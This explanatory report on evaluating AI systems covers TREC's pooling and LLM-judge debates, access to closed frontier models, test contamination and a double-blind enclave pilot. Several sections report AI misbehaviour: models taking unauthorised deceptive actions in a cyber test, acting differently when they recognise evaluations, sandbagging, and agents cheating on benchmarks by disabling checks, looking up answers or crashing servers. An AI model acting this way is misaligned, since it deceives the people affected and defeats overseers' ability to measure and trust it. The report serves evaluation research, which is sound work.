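One odd run revealed the problem. Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research, had entered a system that searched the AQUAINT collection of news stories for 50 topics from earlier years. Most systems started from the words of the topic, but Buckley's built its queries from 250 terms that were common in documents already judged relevant in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents it contributed to the pool, about 405 were relevant and had not been contributed by any of the other 49 runs. Without those documents in the answer key, the run's MAP would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266.

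Buckley and colleagues blamed the words in the topic titles. A sensible search system ranks documents containing those words near the top. A larger collection has more such documents, and eventually they fill all the places each run gets in the pool, which for AQUAINT were its top 55 results. Assessors would then never see a relevant article that used different words. The average title word appeared in 72% of AQUAINT's known relevant documents, against 59% in the older collection, and AQUAINT's figure was higher for 48 of the 50 topics.

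The low figure for the 2005 web pages is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If every team searches in much the same way, they all miss the same documents, and leaving out any one team changes little. A later system that uses a new method would then get no credit for finding relevant documents that nobody judged.

Three of the four researchers who reported this flaw, including Voorhees, worked at NIST, so the agency helped expose a weakness in its own test. They considered several remedies, including move-to-front pooling, in which assessors next judge a document from whichever system has just produced a relevant one. In a trial, assessors using this method found 79% of the known relevant documents while reading only 48% of the irrelevant ones. It still did not remove the bias from very large collections.

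### What a TREC score can support

Voorhees says TREC scores should be used only to compare systems. Absolute scores mean little because they change with the assessor and the collection, and because even people cannot reach the theoretical maximum of 1.0. By her rule, a higher score in TREC-8 than in TREC-7 would not show that search had improved.

Measuring progress requires running old and new systems on the same documents and topics. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Buckley, Amit Singhal and Mandar Mitra, who ran successive versions of systems on the 1992 collection. Their own system, SMART, improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year. Small gaps between systems need caution even within a single collection, because later research suggested that about 50 topics, the usual number at TREC, were needed before a difference of five percentage points could reliably predict which system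 would be better in use.

TREC's basic method also simplifies what people do when they search. It counts any document on the topic as relevant and judges each one separately, so ten articles repeating the same facts can all earn full credit. It does not allow for people changing their minds about what they want as they read. Voorhees replies that laboratory tests are cheaper and better at showing why a system fails, and that many techniques developed in the laboratory have improved working systems. This is a fair defence of using the method to develop search technology. Whether people find what they need more easily is a question of construct validity, and answering it requires studies of users.

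### The spam track

TREC divides its work into tracks, each with its own task. Rowe and colleagues list spam among the newer areas it expanded into. Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo in Canada organised the first spam track in 2005. For spam, participants submitted their software to TREC. A realistic test of a spam filter needs legitimate mail as well as junk, and few people want strangers to read their mail.

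Cormack and Lynam used both protocols. They distributed some public collections of email, and participants ran their own filters on them. For three private collections, participants handed over working filters and the organisers ran them, so the messages stayed with the organisers.

A standard test program gave the filter messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The filter labeled each message as spam or legitimate and scored how likely it was to be spam. The program then revealed the correct label so the filter could learn from it before the next message. This imitated a user who corrects every mistake immediately, which real users seldom do. Blocking legitimate mail and letting spam through trade off against each other, like the two kinds of error in face matching.

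Software submission was practical here for much the same reasons as in FRTE. People had labelled the messages before the test, so there was no need to wait for a pool.

### The economic study

NIST commissioned the research institute RTI International to work out whether TREC had been worth the money. Rowe and colleagues compared 1991 to 2009 with an imagined history in which no public agency had supported such a programme. They interviewed experts and surveyed researchers online, and the survey received 404 responses, 93 of them from the United States. Their main technique was contingent valuation, asking people directly how much a resource is worth to them.

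In 2009 dollars, TREC had cost NIST and its partners about $29 million over 19 years, and users had spent about $1 million adopting its resources. Rowe and colleagues estimated the benefits to American researchers at $105 million from the survey alone and $153 million when they extrapolated beyond it. They discounted costs and benefits at 7% a year, which gave a benefit-to-cost ratio between 3.35 and 5.07.

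Those figures come from the opinions of people who liked TREC. About 83% of the American respondents had attended a workshop, and 85% of those who had used the test collections rated them very important. Researchers who had found no use for TREC were less likely to answer, and even regular users can only guess what their work would have cost without it. The survey is still good evidence that researchers valued the collections, and the estimated benefits could be much too high and still exceed TREC's average cost of about $1.5 million a year.

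The claims about TREC's benefits to the public are weaker. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, and Rowe and colleagues calculated that without it Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search. But he told the RTI team that TREC's influence on web search had declined from the early 2000s, when its collections failed to keep up in size with those search companies used.

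### Generated answers and language models as judges

TREC's recent tracks include tests of systems that write answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and a language model writes a reply based on them. TREC's RAG track started in 2024, with separate tasks for searching, writing and doing both.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the organisers took that year's topics from recent Bing search logs, close to the July submission date. Participants could use commercial language models, and recent questions reduced the risk of contamination.

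The guidelines of the TREC RAG Track (2025) limited answers to 400 words, divided into sentences with citations to passages in a fixed collection, so an assessor could check a sentence against its source. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports longer, narrative questions and more than 150 submissions. Researchers from Waterloo and Microsoft coordinated the track, one of ten at NIST's thirty-fourth TREC, held online in December 2025.

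Language models could also do the judging. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) described a range of ways to divide the work between people and machines, and included a small trial of how far the two agreed. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced a free tool that reproduced a method from Microsoft's Bing, in which a language model grades how well a passage answers a query. In tests on TREC data from 2019 to 2023, the tool's judgments correlated highly with the rankings of effective search systems.

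The 2024 RAG track compared four judging procedures. People did all the judging in the first, and UMBRELA did it all in the second. In the third, UMBRELA filtered the passages before people judged them, and in the fourth, people refined UMBRELA's judgments. The fully automatic procedure ranked the competing systems much as the human assessors did, which is a serious argument for automation given the cost of a hundred thousand human judgments. Voorhees had defended human assessors on similar grounds, because their disagreements left the rankings almost unchanged.

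*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) responds that a language model that judges relevance does the same task as one that ranks search results. Its close agreement with human assessors may therefore only show that it is a good search system. In the 2024 track, the WaterlooClarke team tried to exploit this overlap by using a language model's relevance judgments to rank passages in the last step of its search.

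If the judging model gives top marks to passages that repeat the question without answering it, a competing system that ranks its results with the same model will put those passages first and score highly because of the shared mistake. Human assessors would mark the passages as irrelevant.

The critics have the stronger argument when scores matter. Voorhees studied human judges whose quirks had no particular connection with the systems they judged. If the judge and a competitor use similar language models, their errors can coincide, and averaging over more topics will not remove the competitor's advantage. The 2024 comparison is good evidence that automatic judging works when few teams are trying to exploit it, but weaker evidence of what would happen if every team knew that a language model would award the marks.

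TREC is now testing automatic judges in its 2026 Auto-Judge track. Participants had until 30 September to submit their judges as code, according to TREC's instructions. The judges score anonymised runs from two other tracks, and the organisers will compare their scores with human assessments after the conference.

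## Why closed frontier models cannot be submitted like face recognition software

NIST could run face matchers on its own machines, and TREC's organisers could run spam filters, because developers submitted them as working programs. This works only if the program contains everything it needs, stays the same throughout the test, fits on the evaluator's machines, and behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A compiled face recognition library easily meets these conditions, but a closed frontier model is hard to reconcile with any of them.

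### A service with many parts

A commercial chatbot's answers depend on more than the model's weights. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Filters, often smaller models known as classifiers, check requests and answers for dangerous material. The model may use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, and an effort setting controls how much it reasons before answering. Any of these can change a score. A developer who submitted only the weights would leave most of them out, and one who submitted the whole system would also have to supply the services it uses, such as a search engine.

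A tester therefore has to decide which combination to test. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber filters switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). These included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails, and the institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. The result is evidence about those models without their filters, which matters if someone steals the weights or bypasses the safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence about the product that ordinary customers use.

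The service can also hide information that a tester needs. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may mark the task as correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Some developers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an outsider cannot always check every step.

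### A version that stays the same

Each file that NIST accepts for face recognition testing carries the developer's cryptographic signature, so nobody can swap the program during the test without NIST noticing. When an evaluator uses an API, they request a model by name, and the developer decides which model handles the request.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its computer code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed but perhaps not its ability. They had a point, but a test score published in March would still have described a different version from the June one.

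Developers now commonly offer dated versions that they promise not to alter. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how an outsider could check such a promise. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within one set do. The statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

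discrepancy = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose the average similarity within each set is 0.6. If the average similarity between the sets is also 0.6, the discrepancy is zero. If it is 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.2, and the tester then has to work out how often chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large.

With about ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. The method requires a trusted copy of the model, which for a closed model only the developer has. An outsider can still compare a closed API's answers with its earlier ones, but that would show only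 that something had changed.

A model's answers can also change by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. During the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to wrongly configured servers. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, and users' complaints brought it to light. A government tester using the same service that day could have recorded the fault as a weakness of the model.

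### Hardware

A face matcher can run on one processor core, but closed frontier models need far more computing power. Their developers seldom publish their size, though open-weight models indicate the scale. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A tester would need nine Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights, and more chips to answer thousands of test questions at a reasonable speed.

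Governments can buy or rent such machines, and CAISI runs some open-weight models itself, so the hardware would make submission expensive but not impossible. The software that runs a closed model is a harder problem, because the developer writes it and tunes it to particular chips. Claude runs on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and one of the 2025 faults affected only Google's. A tester who received the weights would also need that software, or would need to show that a substitute gave the same answers.

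### Models that recognise a test

A face matcher cannot tell a NIST photograph from a customer's, and nothing in its training would make it treat them differently. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, and test questions are often recognizable. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92.

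Whether a model can tell a test from real use matters because it may behave differently in each. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence of this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe training two OpenAI models to reason through a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the models reasoned that they were being tested and more common when they reasoned that the situation was real. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

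The problem had grown by February 2026. In the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that Apollo had found no clear instances of serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some results much more than others. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, it is capable of doing so whether or not it recognised the test. A clean record in a test of whether a model would deceive its user is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Submitting the model as software would not solve this, since it could recognise a test on NIST's machines too. But holding the weights would give testers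 better ways to check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

### Access by agreement

Governments have negotiated access to closed models one developer at a time. Under agreements made in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. After Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, every major American frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

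The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations without making it public. According to NIST, staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

The most useful concession developers make to testers is access to versions with weaker safeguards. If a filter blocks every request for help with an attack, a tester learns that the filter works but not what the model could do without it. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully guarded, along with the scores that its classifiers assigned to messages. The testers could then look for weaknesses in the safeguards as well as dangerous abilities in the model. The developer still prepares each version, and the tester has to trust that the versions differ only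 in their safeguards.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that added a second channel, run mainly by the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, consults on the design of the process, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

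Under the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", which it chooses with the government. The administration first proposed 90 days and postponed a signing planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order requires terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. It refers only to "access", so a developer could comply without handing over its weights.

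Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so its contents are known only through press reports. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own, which would restrict a company's use of its unreleased model during the review. Officials also asked for versions as close as possible to the one the public would get, which partly addresses the problem that results from an early version may not apply to the finished product.

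The framework leaves out open-weight models and, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported, places no restriction on them once they are public. It therefore covers the models that the government cannot run itself. This has some logic, since officials can download and test published weights without permission. But a developer cannot recall weights once they are published, so a test before release would be particularly valuable for these models.

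People disagree about how voluntary the framework is. The order rules out using its terms to create a mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". About two weeks before officials finished it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can legally refuse to take part, but it may face other consequences. Either way, testers have no legal right to any particular depth of access.

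That was still true in early December 2026. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unsettled whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect UK AISI. The American AI Security Act, introduced by two members of the House of Representatives on 10 November, would make access mandatory instead of voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, for 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. The requirement would apply again after any substantial modification. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

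The companies that signed September's White House accord on AI safety promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit how much outside evaluators see, or stop using them.

### What each level of access supports

Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Under black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Under white-box access, the tester can also see the weights and the calculations inside the model. Grey-box access falls in between. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information about how the developer built the model, including its training data and internal test results.

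| Access | What the tester can do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public service | Send prompts and read the answers | What the product did in the tested settings |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | The same, with fewer refusals and filters | A better estimate of what the model can do, and of how much the safeguards block |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether a missing ability appears after a little training |
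| Weights | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether a repeat on the same copy gives the same result |

Querying a model can prove that it has an ability but can't easily prove that it lacks one. If a tester tries 500 prompts and none produces a working exploit, the 501st still might. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats such results as a lower limit on the worst a model could do. The paper tested methods that developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that 16 steps of further training could undo even the best of them. A tester limited to prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

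UK AISI researchers tested how well different kinds of access reveal a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of which did badly on purpose in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Prompts failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examine the model's internal workings looked more promising but were also unreliable. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for finding out what a model can do, but an improvement afterwards is weak evidence that the model was sandbagging.

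Access to a model's internal workings helps most when the model recognises tests. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that misbehaviour increased in some cases when it suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test. Evaluators could not run this experiment through an ordinary API, and its results are hard to interpret because altering a model's internals may have other effects.

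*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats the depth of access, the information supplied and the time allowed as separate questions. These distinctions matter for CAISI's agreements, because "pre-deployment access" could mean a month with a model without safeguards and its training records, or a few days with an API.

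### Why developers keep the weights

A thief who stole a compiled face matcher from NIST would gain one product in a crowded market. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights, and has the hardware, can run the whole model without paying the developer, train it further and remove its safeguards. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the files are so large. Sending a copy to a government laboratory would require an exception to those limits and security at a second site.

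Some developers also have reason to distrust the government receiving their weights. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and Tom's Hardware reported in May that two lawsuits were unresolved. A government with the weights could remove such restrictions itself. A contract could forbid this, but the company would need the courts to enforce it against the government.

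These are good reasons not to send weights to an agency, but weaker reasons to refuse deeper tests. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors work at secure sites, or run their own analysis programs on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights. Testers could then fine-tune a model or examine its internal signals. The developer would have to build the facility and lend staff to it, and testers would still have to trust the developer's claim that they were testing the same model the public would get.

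Government-funded research centres might make more trustworthy hosts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed using centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors under Executive Order 14409, because they already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. A developer would have less reason to fear a rival or a hostile department at such a centre, though it would still have to send its weights outside its own building or allow a connection to them from outside.

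## Keeping test questions secret from models that run on their developers' servers

NIST never gives out the photographs it uses to test face recognition. However, an evaluator who tests a closed model through an API has to send every question to the company being tested, because the model runs on that company's servers. The evaluator can still hide the questions from the public and from rival developers, but not from the company being tested, which has the most to gain from seeing them.

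### What happens to one question

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether a model can find a flaw in some industrial control software. The tester's program puts the question into a request, adds a key that identifies the tester's account, encrypts the request, and sends it. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers in transit, but the developer's server has to decrypt the question so that the model can process it. The server may run the question through safety filters, add the system prompt, and generate an answer. It may also write the question and answer to a log that engineers can use to investigate faults or misuse.

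Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that testing a model through its developer's API exposes the questions to the developer in plain text. Logged questions could get into training data by accident, for example if staff collect old conversations to train the next model. The developer could also train on them deliberately, since the account key shows which requests come from the government. The tester keeps the answers secret, but the developer could pay an expert to work them out.

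Tests of agents also expose much of the test environment to the developer, because at each step the agent's software typically sends the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its earlier commands.

The usual safeguard is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the provider promises not to keep the prompts and answers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, requires one from every provider whose models it tests. It also works with providers to prevent accidental data storage.

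Only the provider can directly check that it has kept this promise. The evaluator sees the API's replies, but not the company's logs, backups or training files. If a later model recites the questions, the evaluator has good grounds for suspicion. However, testers cannot undo contamination even when they detect it, as *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a private translation benchmark, observes. The agreements still have some value, because a developer that broke one would risk a lawsuit and its relationship with the evaluator, but they offer less protection against a mistake that nobody notices.

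### How much contamination raises scores

The best evidence on contamination comes from public benchmarks, which can enter training data from the web without any leak through an API. A clear example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software that CAISI has also used. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, because they had learned details that the tests required but the problem description left out.

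Scores have also risen fast on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder test that OpenAI encouraged others to use instead. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, frontier models' pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The models had certainly improved at programming, but the scores alone cannot show how much of the rise came from familiarity with the tasks.

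Contamination can also happen early in a model's development. A base model has finished its first, largest stage of training but has not yet been refined into a product. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Researchers who build on such a model start with one that is already contaminated.

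How much leaked questions raise a model's scores depends on how often the model has seen them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models trained on text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. A single copy in a very large training set may therefore raise scores much less than a benchmark copied across the web. But a developer can train repeatedly on a small set of questions, so even one leak could matter.

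Estimates of contamination in models in use vary widely. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. They estimated that this raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites contamination of up to 91.8% on popular multilingual benchmarks. A few points can reverse the order of two closely matched models, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores don't necessarily change a ranking.

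If every model gains about four points, a buyer can still compare them fairly well. But a security agency testing whether a model can carry out a particular attack could mistake a memorised solution for an ability that would work on new targets.

The case for stricter secrecy is that developers have the opportunity and incentive to train on questions a government sends through an API, and evaluators cannot tell whether they have. These studies do not show that any developer has done so.

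### Hidden, fresh and single-use questions

ARC Prize divides its hidden puzzles into two sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles that go to commercial APIs and so "carry some risk of leakage", and another 120 that are fully private. ARC Prize allows no internet access during tests on the private set, so closed models that run on their developers' servers cannot take them. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets might reveal a leak, but this comparison is impossible for closed models, for which a leak is most likely.

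Hidden questions also make a test harder to check, because outsiders have no easy way to find mistakes in the answer key. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks bring their own trust problems. One compromise is to publish part of the test. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, by the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describes a safety test with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language.

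Evaluators can also write new questions after a model has finished training. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recently published questions and programming problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents FLAME, a system that generates new questions. Its developers hid one of the wrong options in each multiple-choice question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it. A model can seldom work out the exact wording of a wrong option, so a correct guess suggests it has memorised the question. All three models guessed correctly far less often on FLAME's questions than on existing benchmarks.

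Measuring progress requires giving old and new systems the same test, as NIST could with its face photographs, so fresh questions make progress harder to measure. A fresh question sent through an API is secret from the developer only the first time it is used.

An evaluator could therefore discard each question after a single use, but replacing the questions would take a lot of expert time. If an expert needs three hours to write and check a question, a 500-question test would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year, and the next model would require 500 new questions. Sending the same questions to several developers on the same day would spread this work across several models, but developers release their models on different days.

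### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test designed to keep the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine can turn it off but should not be able to read the enclave's memory. The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so users can check that nobody has substituted a different program.

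Google held the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and the code that runs it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

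Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which in simplified form is:

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side requests the attestation and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
3. If necessary, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
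4. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection. It may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs the test only after both approve.
6. The enclave sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

In the AVERI test, the model answered prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them. Trask and colleagues give no scores, because the test was meant to show that the procedure worked.

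The estimate of less than 5% in extra computing cost comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from a measurement in the pilot. Most of the cost came from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. No figure is given for this work, but a review of another Google system, Private AI Compute, gives some idea of the scale. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, used ten consultants and 100 person-days for that review, which did not cover the whole system.

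The pilot also left AVERI relying on Google more than the term "double-blind" implies. An enclave protects its users if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. Here Google was the cloud provider, owned the model under test, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Running the model on only open-source components would have taken Google a major engineering effort, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Both sides also had to trust the chip makers' secret keys and some unpublished low-level software.

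Trask and colleagues acknowledge the uninspected code and Google's part in verifying the attestation, and leave improvements to future work. A government could also rent the enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the model. Even a perfect enclave would not prove that the uploaded weights were the ones used in the commercial service. Model size is also a problem, because the largest models need many chips working together, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work.

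The pilot was still a clear advance on the first trial of the idea. In 2024 UK AISI and Anthropic used PySyft to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial showed what security and other features a test involving real secrets would need.

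CAISI has also begun work on the method. Its *Announcement* (2026), released on 27 March, describes a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. The two plan to use PySyft, and CAISI expects the results to inform voluntary standards for measuring AI, including its effects on productivity. CAISI was not a partner in Google's pilot five months later, and the agreement does not require any developer to put a model into an enclave.

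### Agents that cheat

Keeping the questions out of training data is not enough when the system under test can use a computer. In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search records of its past agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. This can be "solution contamination", in which an agent finds the answer during the test, or "grader gaming", in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

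| Test | What some agents did | Logs in which cheating led to success (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security exercises | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, based on known software flaws | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

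Most of these rates are tiny, but the last could change a conclusion. If an agent appears to succeed on 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, and 4.8 percentage points of that come from crashing the server, its real success rate is 15.2%, and almost a quarter of its apparent successes are false. The rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

Others have found larger effects. NIST reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked its agents' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic rewrote common tests to make them impossible, so any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

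Hamin and Edelman's definition does not depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. A human programmer might reasonably look up a newer version of the code, but a tester can't measure an agent's ability to fix bugs if the agent copies the fix. Ignoring such cases also disadvantages models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes, and agreeing on what agents may use in each test. Cutting off the internet would stop agents from looking up answers, but it would make many tasks less realistic and would not stop an agent from tricking the scoring program. In July 2026, agents being tested reached outside systems, so evaluators also need to check that the barriers around a test work.

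For now, an evaluator can keep its questions fully secret from a model's developer only if it can run the model itself, as CAISI does with some open-weight models. For small closed models, an enclave can come close, but it requires lawyers, code reviewers and some trust in the companies that supply the machines. Nobody has yet shown that enclaves work for the largest closed models, whose abilities worry governments most. Evaluators of those models should assume that the developer may have kept every question they send, and should save their best questions for the tests that matter most.

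## NIST's sealed tests for vision-language and text-generating models

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, announcing it on the 27th according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. AITE applies the face recognition protocol to newer kinds of model, so developers hand over a model and NIST tests it on data they never see. NIST built the first three tests for vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. It also plans to have developers submit their software in its GenAI Text Challenge, which covers systems that write text and systems that try to detect machine-written text.

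### Two ways to take part in AITE

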